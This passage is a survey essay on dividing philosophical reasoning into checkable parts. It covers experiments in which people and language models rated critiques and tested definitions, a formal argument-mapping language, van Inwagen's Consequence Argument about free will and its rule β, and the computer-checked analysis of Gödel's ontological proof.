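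Quine and Rawls don't prove that such a decision can't be divided. A philosopher considers only a few of her beliefs at a time, perhaps over many years, so Harth's question of what she carries from one to the next applies here too. In a tree, the judge making the final comparison would need to see which beliefs each side keeps and which it gives up. For the orchard, that might fit on a page. It would still take a lot of work, because somebody has to repeat the comparison whenever an answer lower down changes, and the page may leave out whatever made one of those beliefs so hard to give up.

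## What do experiments on philosophical arguments show?

Three recent projects split up philosophical material, whereas most of the tasks so far, from film reviews to physics puzzles, had answers that someone could look up. Cooper and colleagues divide the verdict on an objection into separate scores. *The Counterexample Game* (Drucker and Mahowald, 2026) divides the search for a definition into rounds and uses a new copy of a language model for each step. *Beyond Natural Language* (He and Liu, 2026) divides a debate about mathematical objects into premises, inferences and objections that a program can process.

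### Several scores for one objection

Cooper and colleagues collected 442 positions on subjects such as ethics, decision theory, the philosophy of mind and the risks of AI, mostly from books, blogs, magazines and students' essays. They paired these with 951 critiques, about half of them written by language models. Emery Cooper rated nearly all the critiques, and five other people gave second opinions on some, for a total of 1,458 ratings. Rating a critique of a short position took 5 to 15 minutes when the critique was also short.

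Raters score each critique from 0 to 1 on several dimensions:

- **Centrality:** how much of the position would collapse if the claims under attack were false.
- **Strength:** how far the critique refutes the claims it attacks.
- **Correctness:** how much of what the critique says is true.
- **Clarity:** how well a careful reader can pin down what the critique means.
- **Dead weight:** how much of the text adds nothing to the argument.

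They also score whether the critique keeps to a single issue, and give it an overall mark.

The project depends on Cooper and colleagues' thesis that arguments are easier to judge than conclusions. They add that it is sometimes easier to judge one dimension at a time. They find the thesis hard to justify in theory, but point out that philosophers have settled few of their big debates, while both sides often agree on which arguments matter. The scoring rules are meant to keep the focus on arguments. For example, a critique of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical, has to give a reason against it, and reporting that most philosophers reject dualism adds nothing to the critique's strength score.

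### Why strength and centrality have to be multiplied

Two of the dimensions, centrality and strength, proved hard to separate. Suppose a critic objects that approval voting, which lets people vote for as many candidates as they like, violates a certain criterion, and that this criterion is extremely important. The system does violate it, but the criterion is in fact unimportant. A rater could take the critic's target to be the claim that approval voting is a good system, which is central but which the objection barely weakens. That might mean a centrality of 1 and a strength of 0.1. A rater could also take the target to be the claim that approval voting meets the criterion, which the objection refutes completely but which hardly matters. That might mean a centrality of 0.1 and a strength of 1, which gives the same product of 0.1.

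The product of centrality and strength is the proportion by which a critique should reduce the confidence of a reader who starts out fully convinced of the position. An average would not measure this. If a critique addresses a position's central claim but does nothing to weaken it, its centrality is 1 and its strength is 0, so the average is 0.5 but the product is 0.

Four people rated a real critique of approval voting, namely that it forces people to vote tactically. A voter who likes two candidates almost equally may do better to vote for only one.

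| Rater | Centrality | Strength | Product | Overall mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.34 | 0.35 |
| Finnveden | 0.34 | 0.94 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Nguyen | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.28 | 0.27 |
| Oesterheld | 0.33 | 0.63 | 0.21 | 0.29 |

Cooper and Finnveden differ by 0.27 on strength but by only about 0.02 on the product. The team therefore uses only the product when it compares raters or tests models.

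This makes it a bad idea to have one person score strength and another score centrality, because the product makes sense only if the same person chooses the target for both scores. Multiplying Cooper's centrality score by Finnveden's strength score gives 0.47, and multiplying Oesterheld's centrality score by Nguyen's strength score gives 0.18. Both figures lie outside the range of the four raters' own products. In the imagined case, two workers who chose different targets could arrive at 0.01 or 1.

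### Aunt Dahlia's beliefs

One position in the dataset tries to refute the view, usually traced to David Hume, that no moral conclusion follows from purely factual premises:

1. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.
2. Everything Aunt Dahlia believes is true.
3. So Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline.

The conclusion is a moral claim, but it follows from two premises that look factual. The first is that somebody holds certain beliefs, and the second is that her beliefs are true.

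One critique is that the first premise already contains an "ought". This is a mistake, because someone who thinks that nobody has any moral duties could still accept that Aunt Dahlia believes in one. All three raters gave this critique a centrality of 1, but at most 0.1 for strength and 0.05 overall. A better critique is that the "ought" is in the second premise. If Aunt Dahlia has beliefs about what people ought to do, anyone who says that all her beliefs are true is also saying that people ought to do those things. All three raters gave this critique full marks for strength and at least 0.95 overall.

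Claude Opus 4, a model from 2025, worked through the dimensions one at a time and gave the mistaken critique 0.9 for strength, 1.0 for correctness and 0.9 overall. It noted that the first premise is grammatically a description, but then concluded that the premise implicitly makes a moral claim through the content of the belief.

Splitting the verdict did not help here because the scores for strength, correctness and the overall mark all depended on whether the first premise makes a moral claim. Opus 4 misjudged that, so all three scores were wrong. Separate scores make it easier to locate the error, but they are not independent checks. A narrower question about the argument itself might have worked better, such as "Could someone who denies that anybody ought to do anything accept the first premise?" Cooper and colleagues did not try this, but they found that models reasoned more thoroughly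 after seeing worked examples, which prevented some but not all mistakes of this kind.

### How far the raters agreed

Cooper and colleagues measure agreement by the distance between two ratings, which is 0 if the ratings are identical. Half of the distance comes from the overall marks, and the other half usually comes from the dimensions, with the most weight on the product of strength and centrality.

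They tested agreement on 52 critiques of 19 positions. Four people rated all of them, and two more rated 43 and 23 of them. Everyone first worked without seeing the others' ratings. The group then discussed the differences for seven to eight hours over two meetings, and also in writing. Raters were supposed to change a rating only for a reason related to the argument, not merely because others disagreed.

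| | Distance from the group's average final rating |
|---|---|
| Individual raters before the discussion | 0.081 to 0.127 |
| Individual raters after the discussion | 0.058 to 0.069 |
| GPT-5 | 0.169 |

After the discussion, each person's ratings are close to the average partly because they count towards it. But much of Cooper's improvement came before the meetings, when she reread most of her ratings with the best models' verdicts for comparison. Her distance fell from 0.123 to 0.077. She felt that rereading helped much more than the models did, which suggests that many of her early differences from the group were oversights.

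The large disagreements between raters mostly came from different readings of a text or different views about how much detail a critique needs. Differences over philosophical conclusions contributed much less. In one case, raters who disagreed about whether a critique's conclusion was correct still largely agreed on how strong the critique was.

Three large disagreements remained after the meetings. In the first, each side still found the other's reading of the text implausible. The second concerned the position that only interference by other people can make someone unfree. The critique was that this position oddly counts a person as unfree to walk if their government had their legs removed at birth, but not if they were born without legs. The overall marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.78, depending on how compelling each rater found the comparison. The third concerned a proposal to make every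 neighbourhood match the country's ethnic proportions. The critique was that people have a right to choose where they live. The marks ranged from 0.13 to 0.70 because the raters disagreed about whether anyone making such a proposal would already have taken that right into account.

Cooper and colleagues think some of these difficulties support their view that context makes arguments easier to judge. In another example, the position is that choosing an embryo that will be deaf is morally similar to deafening a newborn baby. The critique is that an act is wrong only if it is worse for somebody, and the deaf child would otherwise not have existed. Many people find this principle attractive at first, but philosophers have raised serious objections to it. A rater has to decide whether to consider those objections, which neither text mentions. A fuller position text would have removed this doubt.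 The team's view about context is plausible, but they did not have people rate the same critique with and without the extra context.

The main thesis also lacks a direct test, because the team measured agreement about critiques but not about the positions themselves, and so could not compare the two. The raters were a small group using one detailed set of rules, and the team accepts that other raters might have produced different results.

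### Whether separate scores make a better verdict

A shared scoring scheme can itself produce agreement. *Beyond the Illusion of Consensus* (2026) measured this with language models as judges. The correlation between the models' scores was about 0.24 when each model made up its own criteria, and rose to about 0.62 when they shared only the names of the dimensions. The names contained no information about the texts, so sharing them made the scores more alike without giving the models anything that would make them more accurate.

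*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found a similar gap between agreement and accuracy. Its procedure splits a scoring guide into small criteria and uses a model to clarify some of them. Across three datasets, the judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) compared guides that use one overall score with guides that use several separate scores, on essays and other texts. The separate scores did not consistently bring models closer to human judgments, partly because the results depended heavily on how the experimenters combined the scores.

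These studies did not use philosophical critiques, but they give reason to doubt that a judge improves just by scoring more dimensions. Separate dimensions may still help people find out why they disagree. Cooper and colleagues kept strength and centrality separate in their rules for that reason, although they score models only on the product of the two.

### Newer models on the same critiques

The original tests used models from 2025. In one test, a model sees critiques of the same position and loses points whenever it ranks a critique above one that humans marked higher. It loses more points when the human marks are further apart. The average loss was 0.173 for random guessing, 0.099 for Opus 4, and 0.080 for GPT-5, which did best. Random guessing loses half the available points, so GPT-5 lost a little under a quarter of them. Extra reasoning before the answer made little difference.

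Later models are better at this. In *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge*, Claude Opus 4.8 had an average loss of 0.050 when it reasoned first and 0.065 when it did not, so reasoning did help in this test. The comparison with GPT-5 is rough because the test was small and used a different selection of critiques.

The same work looked at bad critiques, meaning those the human expert had scored 0.1 or lower. A smaller model, Qwen 3.6-27B, gave 0.9 or more to 29% of the model-written bad critiques and 10% of the human-written ones. After training on a few hundred expert ratings, it gave no bad critique a score that high. The training still helped when the researchers reworded the critiques, so the model had not simply memorised phrases. It may have learned to distrust some other surface feature, but a modest number of ratings fixed at least part of the problem.

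By August 2026 the dataset had grown to 560 positions, 1,461 critiques and 2,140 ratings. *Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) combined it with two other tests into an index. Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, against an estimated maximum of about 91. The team loosely expected models to start reaching the limit of the critique ratings in about a year. Epoch AI explains that this limit is below a perfect score because a model's score is its correlation with the experts' average mark, and the experts do not agree perfectly.

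One of the other tests needs no expert ratings. Separate copies of a model estimate related probabilities, such as the probability of A and the probability of A and B together, and a program checks that the second is no higher than the first. This works for a claim about free will even if nobody knows whether the claim is true. A model could pass by giving wrong but consistent answers, but if it fails, at least one of its answers must change.

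### Definitions attacked and repaired

Philosophers have long tested definitions by looking for counterexamples. In Plato's *Republic*, Cephalus suggests that justice is paying back debts. Socrates responds with the case of a man who lends a weapon while sane and asks for it back after going mad. Drucker and Mahowald had language models test definitions in the same way. Drucker, a philosopher, wrote simple definitions of 20 concepts, such as "friend", "game" and "to lie". In each round, one copy of a model described a counterexample to the current definition, and another copy revised the definition.

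This divides a philosophical inquiry much as Relay divided a programming problem. In half of the chains, each copy saw only the current definition, while in the other half it also saw all earlier counterexamples and repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 was the only model in the ten-round chains. In the 50-round chains, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash took turns at random.

The two researchers and three philosophy graduate students judged 60 counterexamples from early rounds of the Opus chains. On average, they accepted 32%. Opus 4.5 accepted 60% of the same counterexamples. A person and Opus disagreed 108 times, and in 96 of those cases the person rejected a counterexample that Opus accepted.

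Some counterexamples were easy to judge. A model challenged the definition "A game is an activity done for fun" by describing a professional poker player who is under stress and not enjoying it, and everyone accepted the counterexample because poker is still a game. After the definition was repaired, another counterexample described children playing make-believe without fixed rules. Four of the five people said that this is not a game, so it didn't count against the definition. Opus accepted the counterexample, partly on the grounds that developmental psychologists call make-believe a game.

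The five people disagreed about other cases. One definition said that to accuse someone is "to say someone did something wrong", and the counterexample was a mother telling her child, "You left the milk out again." Three people accepted the counterexample, and one thought the definition covered the case. The fifth found the definition ambiguous, because it could mean either that the act really was wrong or that the speaker calls it wrong.

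Drucker and Mahowald measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. For the ten pairs of human raters, it ranged from 0.10 to 0.38. The two people who agreed most often gave the same verdict on 78% of the counterexamples, but their kappa was only 0.34, because two people who each reject about four in five would agree on two-thirds of them by chance. Kappa between Opus and the majority of the human raters was 0.42. Opus was therefore fairly good at telling which counterexamples people would find more convincing, but it accepted counterexamples much more readily than they did. The human raters might have agreed more after a long discussion like the one Cooper's raters had.

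### What fifty rounds produced

In the 50-round chains, the average definition grew from 11 words to 95, and the share of valid counterexamples fell from 48% to 9%. Opus 4.5's accuracy ratings for the definitions rose slightly in the first two rounds and then stayed level. Opus also judged which counterexamples were valid, so the share that people would accept is probably lower still.

The definitions' accuracy did not keep rising, as it should have if valid counterexamples became rarer because the definitions were improving. Instead, the definitions turned into lists of special cases, although the models had been instructed not to merely list exceptions. The models also repeatedly added and dropped some requirements. In the Opus chains, the requirement that an expert understand principles, and not just know facts, appeared or disappeared about four times in ten rounds.

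Showing the models the earlier rounds did not help. In the Opus chains, 35% of the counterexamples were valid with the history and 36% without it. In Liu's chains of game-playing models, by contrast, the full record removed the loss, but that record contained facts about a world with fixed rules. The record here consisted largely of bad objections and the repairs made in response, so a longer record did not necessarily help a model see what was wrong with the definition.

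The procedure also gave no one a chance to reject a bad counterexample, because the model that received it had to revise the definition. If 36% of the counterexamples are valid, more than six in ten revisions try to fix a problem the definition doesn't have. Having someone judge each counterexample before the revision would not fully solve this, because a judge as lenient as Opus would accept many bad ones, and two philosophers would often disagree about which to reject.

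Drucker and Mahowald did not have people play the game under the same conditions, so, as with Relay, nobody knows whether the format or the players caused the failure. Philosophers have improved their analyses of concepts such as causation, but over much longer periods. Some concepts may also have no exact definition. Wittgenstein argued that "game" has none because games share only overlapping similarities.

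### A debate about numbers that a program can read

He and Liu created a formal language called Lara for recording the case for and against a claim. An author lists the claims, the premises, the arguments that connect them, and the objections. For each objection, the author must specify whether it attacks a premise, a conclusion, or the inference between them. They designed Lara mainly for scientific papers, but one of its test cases is a debate about whether mathematical objects, such as numbers, exist.

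The argument for the existence of mathematical objects is that science cannot do without mathematics, so anyone who accepts science should also accept that these objects exist. A nominalist, who denies that they exist, replies that science could be rewritten without them. A fictionalist says that mathematics can be useful without being literally true. Philosophers also disagree about what numbers are, with some holding that they are particular sets and others that something is a number because of its role in a structure.

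A program called the checker determines which arguments in the debate are accepted and which are defeated. It first accepts every argument that no argument attacks, and marks whatever those arguments attack as defeated. It then accepts any argument whose attackers have all been defeated, and repeats both steps until nothing changes.

| Argument | Who attacks it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency is enough for the uses in question | Nobody | Accepted |
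| Mathematics has to be true to be useful | The argument from consistency | Defeated |
| Mathematics can be useful without being true | The argument that it has to be true | Accepted |
| Science can do without mathematical objects | Nobody | Accepted |
| Science needs mathematical objects, so they exist | The fictionalist and the nominalist | Defeated |
| Numbers are particular sets | The structural account | Undecided |
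| Numbers are defined by their role in a structure | The account of numbers as sets | Undecided |

When He and Liu deleted the attack by the argument from consistency, the fictionalist's argument changed from accepted to defeated. The argument that mathematical objects exist would still have been defeated, because the nominalist's attack on it remained.

These results depend on where the written debate ends. Someone who believes in numbers could object that nobody has rewritten most of modern physics without them. If no reply defeated that objection, and another objection defeated the fictionalist, the argument for mathematical objects would be accepted. So "defeated" here means only that the debate as written contains an attack with no successful reply.

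The encoding did make disputed assumptions explicit. The rules required anyone who argued from the needs of science to say why those needs justify belief in mathematical objects, and required the nominalist to say whether the rewriting covers all the science under discussion. The checker rejects an argument that leaves such a question unanswered, but it accepts a bare assumption as an answer, and both answers in this debate were bare assumptions. Similar rules could require anyone who says that the father will never find out about the sale to state whether harm has to be felt, without requiring them to defend the answer.

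He and Liu wrote the debate and its rules themselves, and nobody reviewed whether the formal statements match the ordinary sentences beside them. They do not claim to settle any question about numbers. The case is a demonstration, not an experiment, because it doesn't measure whether people or models judge the debate better with the formal encoding than without it.

Clay (2026), in *Building AI That Can Do Philosophy Better Than Us*, describes a working prototype of a related system called Pensatura. For each argument, it records the premises and a separate claim about how they support the conclusion, which people or models can dispute like any other claim. Barnes and Christiano's meta-debate also allows challenges to the step from premises to conclusion. Pensatura also uses Lean to check formalised arguments and includes a way to assign probabilities.

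Lara's checker has no such measure of strength, so an objection counts in full, however weak, if the rules allow it and nothing defeats it. If someone encoded the argument about Aunt Dahlia along with the objection that its first premise already contains an "ought", and the rules permitted that objection, the checker would mark the argument as defeated. The three human raters also thought the argument fails, but because of its second premise. To correct this, someone would have to notice the mistake and write a reply, which takes the same judgment that Opus 4 got wrong.

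## Which parts of a philosophical question can be checked on their own?

Peter van Inwagen's Consequence Argument about free will concludes that if determinism is true, nobody is ever able to do anything other than what they do. Under determinism, everything people do follows from the laws of nature and the state of the world long before they were born. They have no choice about either, so they seem to have no choice about what follows. Philosophers have examined this argument for about fifty years and have tested nearly every part of it. This section sorts it into parts only as an illustration, since nobody has given the parts to separate workers and measured how well they judge them.

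Journals kept rejecting van Inwagen's argument until one published it in 1975. He recalls in *Thinking about Free Will* (2017) that the referees all considered its conclusion "known to be false". They inferred that the argument contained a mistake somewhere, which is easier than finding it. A worker who receives only a single step can't judge that step by the argument's conclusion.

### Seven lines that a program can check

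Van Inwagen's 1983 version, which Hausmann (2025) sets out in *How to Make Beta Better*, uses an operator N. For any statement *p*, N*p* means "*p*, and no one has, or ever had, any choice about whether *p*". The sign □ means "necessarily", and *p* → *q* means "if *p*, then *q*". Two rules govern N:

- **Rule α (alpha):** from □*p*, infer N*p*. Nobody has a choice about something that could not have been false.
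- **Rule β (beta):** from N*p* and N(*p* → *q*), infer N*q*. If nobody has a choice about whether a comet hits the island tonight, or about whether the harbour floods if it does, then nobody has a choice about whether the harbour floods.

Let P₀ describe the whole world at some moment before there were people, let L be all the laws of nature, and let *p* be any truth, such as "Clarence raises his hand."

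| Line | Statement | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | □((P₀ & L) → *p*) | Determinism |
| 2 | □(P₀ → (L → *p*)) | Line 1, by ordinary logic |
| 3 | N(P₀ → (L → *p*)) | Line 2 and rule α |
| 4 | N P₀ | Premise: nobody has a choice about the distant past |
| 5 | N(L → *p*) | Lines 3 and 4 and rule β |
| 6 | N L | Premise: nobody has a choice about the laws of nature |
| 7 | N *p* | Lines 5 and 6 and rule β |

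Since *p* could be any truth, nobody has a choice about anything.

A program can check this derivation without a definition of N, because it only has to confirm that each line has the form its rule allows. If it were set to allow α and β, it would accept the same seven lines even if N stood for "Mary believes that". The two rules and the two premises still need to be checked, though rule α is hardly in doubt.

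### A coin that nobody tossed

In 1983, van Inwagen was nearly certain of β but knew of no accepted rule from which to derive it. Thirteen years later, Thomas McKay and David Johnson published a counterexample in *A Reconsideration of an Argument against Compatibilism* (1996). (Compatibilism is the view that free will and determinism can both be true.)

They first showed that α and β together imply a third rule, agglomeration, which lets us infer N(*p* & *q*) from N*p* and N*q*. The conditional *p* → (*q* → (*p* & *q*)) is a logical truth, so by α nobody has a choice about it. Applying β to this and N*p* gives N(*q* → (*p* & *q*)), and applying β again to that and N*q* gives N(*p* & *q*).

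Suppose that Sally could toss a coin but leaves it in her pocket. Let *p* be "The coin does not land heads" and *q* be "The coin does not land tails." Both are true. Sally has no choice about *p*, because she can't make the coin land heads, and for the same reason she has no choice about *q*. But she does have a choice about *p* & *q*, because if she tossed the coin, it would land on one side or the other. So agglomeration fails, and if α is sound, β must be invalid.

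This part of the dispute splits very well into separate questions. One worker could answer the question "Sally didn't toss a fair coin, but she could have. Could she have made it land heads?" Another could say whether she could have made it land on one side or the other. Neither would need to have heard of free will, and they could check the case in a minute, although specialists took 13 years to find it.

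Van Inwagen acknowledged the problem in 2000, according to the course text *The Consequence Argument*, and later replaced N with a stricter notion. He calls a truth untouchable if nobody has ever been able to do anything such that, if they did it, the truth *might* be false. If Sally tossed the coin, it might land heads and it might land tails, so neither *p* nor *q* is untouchable, and the case no longer refutes the rule. Hausmann reports that van Inwagen gave the new β "a rather lower subjective probability" than the old one, which was sensible because his only evidence for either was that it seemed right.

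Hausmann has since proved that if *p* and *p* → *q* are both untouchable, so is *q*. A truth is untouchable exactly when it would still be true if any person took any action they are able to take. If someone took such an action, *p* and *p* → *q* would both still be true, so *q* would be true as well. This holds for every person and every such action, so *q* is untouchable. Some logicians dispute one of the proof's principles when it is applied to conditionals that begin with an impossibility, but Hausmann doesn't need those cases because nobody is able to do the impossible.

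Van Inwagen's new definition makes β valid, but it also makes the premises harder to defend because they must be read more strongly. Gustafsson (2017), in *A Strengthening of the Consequence Argument for Incompatibilism*, points out that the premise about laws must now say that nobody can act so that a law even *might* be false, not just that nobody can act so that a law *would* be false. Gustafsson offers a version of the argument with weaker premises.

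David Widerker had proposed a different repair in 1987. He changed the rule so that N*q* follows from N*p* and □(*p* → *q*). Alexander Pruss showed in 2013 that this rule follows from a standard theory of conditionals. But the argument then needs the premise that nobody has a choice about P₀ & L taken together, and the coin example shows that this could be false even if nobody has a choice about either one separately.

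The coin case also depends on a theory of conditionals. On a common reading, Sally can make a statement false if she can do something such that, if she did it, the statement would be false. Waldrop (2022), in *A Problem for Counterfactual Sufficiency*, shows that this reading conflicts with what people say about the coin, which is that tossing it would not give Sally any control over which side comes up. Suppose she tosses it and it lands heads. In David Lewis's popular logic, "If she tossed the coin, it would land heads" is then true simply because both parts are true. So on this reading she could make it land heads. Waldrop concludes that either the reading or that principle of logic must be rejected.

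Merlussi (2022), in *Revisiting McKay and Johnson's counterexample to (β)*, finds that the counterexample also requires denying conditional excluded middle. This principle implies that either the coin would have landed heads if Sally had tossed it, or it would not have. If it would have, she could have made *p* false by tossing it, and if not, she could have made *q* false. Either way she had a choice about one of them, so the counterexample fails. Even if a worker correctly answers that Sally could not have made the coin land heads, specialists can therefore still disagree about whether that answer refutes β.

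### Two ways to break a law of nature

The premise in line 6 is that no one has a choice about the laws of nature. Most people would agree, but Lewis argued in 1981 that this view confuses two abilities.

Beebee, Svedberg and Whittle (2020), in *Nihil Obstat*, explain Lewis's argument with a woman who has put her hand down on her desk. She wasn't tied up or paralysed, so it seems that she could have raised it instead. If determinism is true, raising it would have required a different past or different laws. Lewis thought that if she had raised it, a small exception to the actual laws would have occurred just beforehand. Nothing she did would have been that exception or caused it. So she was able to do something such that, if she had done it, a law would have been broken. It doesn't follow that she was able to break a law herself, by doing something that was a violation or caused one.

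In a review of *Thinking about Free Will*, Graham (2017) says that people's intuitions concern only the ability to break a law by what one does or causes. Everyone agrees that nobody has that ability. Compatibilists need only the other ability, and Graham thinks ordinary people have no firm intuitions about it. Van Inwagen replies that this still credits people with the ability to perform miracles. Graham considers Lewis's answer decisive, but van Inwagen does not accept it.

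The argument's prospects therefore depend on what "no choice about *p*" means:

| Nobody is able to... | Does β hold? | Is the premise about laws true? |
|---|---|---|
| act so that *p* would be false | No, if the coin case stands | Lewis denies it |
| act so that *p* might be false | Yes, by Hausmann's proof | Lewis denies it |
| make *p* false by what they do or cause | No, as Hausmann has argued for readings of this kind | Both sides accept it |

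None of these meanings gives van Inwagen both a secure rule and a premise that his opponents accept. The dishonest debater who counted five primes up to 10 had the same problem with "between 5 and 10". But van Inwagen has openly chosen the second meaning and kept to it, so cross-examination would expose nothing.

His definition strays from ordinary speech. In Hausmann's example, a barber who is able to shave himself, and does, is by the same definition also able to falsify "2 + 2 = 5", because that statement is false while he shaves. Lewis thought that the ordinary meaning of such a phrase doesn't matter, as long as some meaning serves the argument. Benjamin Schnieder objected that the argument is striking because its premises are intuitively plausible, and that people should judge it by an ordinary understanding of the words. If Schnieder is right, a worker who receives line 6 without the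 definition will confidently answer a different question. Including the definition may leave the worker with no intuition about the line.

### What the premises are worth

Graham also has an example that threatens the premise about the past. Alice has no desire to press a button and doesn't press it. She says that she could have, and that if she had, she would have wanted to just beforehand. So she was able to press it, even though the recent past would have been slightly different if she had. Van Inwagen's view implies that she couldn't have pressed the button. Graham finds it more plausible that people keep an ability even when they have no wish to use it.

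In an outline he wrote in 2000, Lewis started from the claim that people often have a choice about what to do, which he considered better known than any philosophical premise against it. He argued that since nobody knows whether the world is deterministic, for all anyone knows people have choices in a deterministic world. From this he inferred that such choices really are possible. Beebee and colleagues call both the starting point and the last inference contentious. They also point out that in 1981 Lewis had only assumed that people in a deterministic world can sometimes do otherwise. In the outline, he sketches an account of that ability, on which someone can do a thing if nothing robustly prevents it. An obstacle is robust if it would still exist in slightly different circumstances.

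Lewis was surer that people have choices than of any premise that would rule out choices under determinism, while van Inwagen is surer that people have no control over the past or the laws of nature. Checking either premise separately has not settled which philosopher is right.

Polling philosophers wouldn't settle it either. In a 2009 survey, 59.1% of the philosophers who responded accepted or leaned towards compatibilism. Van Inwagen suspects that many of them did not mean by "free will" what he means, because philosophers had come to use the term for whatever freedom moral responsibility requires.

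### A proof of God and a missing condition

Computers have gone further with another famous argument, the logician Kurt Gödel's attempt to prove that God exists. In a two-page manuscript from 1970, Gödel characterised "positive" properties only by axioms. Under these axioms, either a property or its opposite is positive, but not both; any property that a positive property necessarily implies is also positive; and necessary existence is positive. A being is God-like if it has every positive property, and Gödel concluded that such a being must exist.

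In *Formalization, Mechanization and Automation of Gödel's Proof of God's Existence*, Benzmüller and Woltzenlogel Paleo (2013) translated a version of Gödel's argument into a formal logic. The logician Dana Scott had written down this version after Gödel showed him the proof. Automatic provers derived the theorems, and two proof assistants, Coq and Isabelle, confirmed the steps. A program called Nitpick found a small model in which all of Scott's axioms are true, which shows that they don't contradict one another.

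Gödel's own axioms do. A prover called LEO-II found the contradiction in 2013, after philosophers had discussed the argument for about forty years without noticing it. It comes from Gödel's definition of an essence. In Scott's version, a property is an essence of a thing if two conditions hold:

1. The thing has the property.
2. The property necessarily implies every property that the thing has.

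Gödel's manuscript lacks the first condition, that a thing must have a property for that property to be its essence. Nothing could have the property of being different from itself, so nothing could have it while lacking some other property. It therefore necessarily implies every property, which makes it an essence of everything by Gödel's definition. He also defined a thing as existing necessarily if, for each of its essences, there must be something that has it. His axioms imply that a necessarily existing thing is at least possible. But if there were such a thing, something would have to be different from itself, which is impossible.

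*Gödel's and Scott's Variants of the Ontological Argument in Lean 4* (2026) reproduces the contradiction in Lean without assuming anything about how possible worlds are related. A prover cannot confirm that Gödel wrote the axioms that produce it, so someone has to check the manuscript. *Computer Science and Metaphysics* (2019) reprints both manuscript pages with those axioms highlighted.

Somebody also has to judge whether a formal statement means the same as the sentence it replaces. The checker can't test this, so the language that He and Liu designed lets an entry record who vouches for the match and whether anyone has reviewed it.

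Scott's version is valid and consistent, but its axioms imply that whatever is true is necessarily true, a result that logicians call modal collapse and many philosophers reject. By rule α, nobody would then have a choice about anything, with or without determinism. Someone who finds this absurd can conclude that at least one of Scott's axioms is false, but the derivation does not show which one. Logicians are still working on variants, and *Demodalising Gödel's God?* (2026) returns to the collapse. The programs have not settled whether necessary existence is a positive property, or whether "positive" has a definite enough meaning for the axioms to be true.

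### Eight kinds of part

The two cases contain most of the kinds of parts found in philosophical arguments. In the last column of this table, "experiment" means researchers have measured how well people or models check such parts, though mostly outside philosophy. "Worked cases" means there are successful examples but no measured error rate, and "argument" means there are only reasons to expect the result.

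| Kind of part | What a checker must see | How reliable the check is | Main difficulty | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validity | All the premises, the conclusion and the rules | Very high for a program; people often miss gaps in ordinary prose | Missing or complex steps | Worked cases for programs; experiment for people |
| Consistency | All the axioms at once | Very high if a program finds a model or a contradiction, but it may find neither | Checking the axioms separately is not enough | Worked cases |
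| Attribution to a text | The passage and enough of what surrounds it | High for exact words, much lower for what a short quotation means | Missing context | Argument for the words; experiment for the meaning |
| Empirical premise | A self-contained claim and the evidence for it | Moderate: automatic checkers ranged from little better than guessing to fairly accurate | Missing context | Experiment |
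| Counterexample | The rule or definition, and the case | Varies: people agreed about a poker player but often disagreed about other cases | Ambiguous wording | Experiment for definitions; argument for rules such as β |
| Meaning of a term | Every use of the term in the argument | Unmeasured; probably better at catching a shift in meaning than a consistent but irrelevant meaning | Ambiguous wording | Argument and a few worked debates |
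| Plausibility of a premise | The premise, its definitions, and what follows from accepting or rejecting it | Unknown, because there is no answer key | Missing context and reasoning that resists splitting | Argument; experiments have measured only agreement about objections |
| Overall weighing | All the premises still in dispute, and what it costs to give up each one | Unknown | Reasoning that resists splitting | Argument |

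Whether a part can be checked reliably depends on whether the checker can compare it with something other than opinion, such as a rule of logic, a manuscript or a measurement, not on how much the checker has to see. To check Gödel's axioms for consistency, a program needs all of them at once, because each could be harmless by itself, but anyone can verify a contradiction once the program finds it. The plausibility of a premise can be hard to judge even when the premise fits on one line.

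Counterexamples fall in between. McKay and Johnson could appeal only to people's judgments about Sally, but those judgments concerned an ordinary coin, so people with opposite views of free will could agree on them. Cases in ethics, such as the slandered man, are less reliable because someone's view of the larger question may already determine their judgment of the case.

### When the checkable parts are not the disputed ones

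Someone could accept all of this and still doubt that it is much use, because philosophers seldom disagree about validity or about what an author wrote. Van Inwagen's later work supports this doubt. Van Inwagen (2025), in *Ginet's Principle*, considers every possible world that might be actual if somebody did something they are able to do. He makes two assumptions about these worlds:

1. They have the same laws as the actual world.
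2. They share at least one momentary state with the actual world.

If determinism is true, no world except the actual one meets both conditions, so nobody can do anything other than what they do. Van Inwagen calls the deduction "straightforward" and the two assumptions "substantive metaphysical theses". He defends the second assumption with Carl Ginet's idea that our freedom is the freedom to add to the past we have been given, but he doesn't expect to convince anyone who rejects it.

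Van Inwagen also explains why people end up disagreeing about such assumptions. Determinism is a thesis about worlds and propositions, while free will concerns what people are able to do. The two theses share almost no vocabulary, so nobody can deduce anything about one from the other without a premise that connects them. Logic does not supply that premise, and anyone who dislikes the conclusion can reject the premise. The orchard argument also needs such a premise, to connect what is bad for a dead man with what his daughter ought to do.

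Philosophers do sometimes dispute the checkable parts, though. For decades, much of the debate about the Consequence Argument concerned whether a rule of inference called β is valid, and Hausmann lists 23 works that discuss this. People could test the rule against an example involving a coin or prove it from simpler principles. After proving a version of the rule, Pruss wrote that the debate should now be about "whether the distant past and laws are up to us". Hausmann draws nearly the same conclusion.

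Once both sides accept that an argument is valid, they also have less choice about what to doubt. Suppose a compatibilist is 90% confident that the conclusion is false. A valid argument can't have a false conclusion unless a premise is false, so her doubts about the two premises must add up to at least 90%. If she is 99% sure that nobody can affect the distant past, she has to be at least 89% confident that people can act so that a law might be false. While β was uncertain, she could have directed most of her doubt at it and never considered what people can do about laws. Lewis openly accepted that people can act in this way. A compatibilist who finds his view incredible now has to be less sure that the past is fixed or less sure that the conclusion is false.

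A compatibilist might reject van Inwagen's definition and use "free will" to mean whatever moral responsibility requires. She can then accept that every truth is untouchable under determinism and deny that this rules out free will. The checks would still have narrowed the original dispute, but she would now be in a different one, about what moral responsibility requires.

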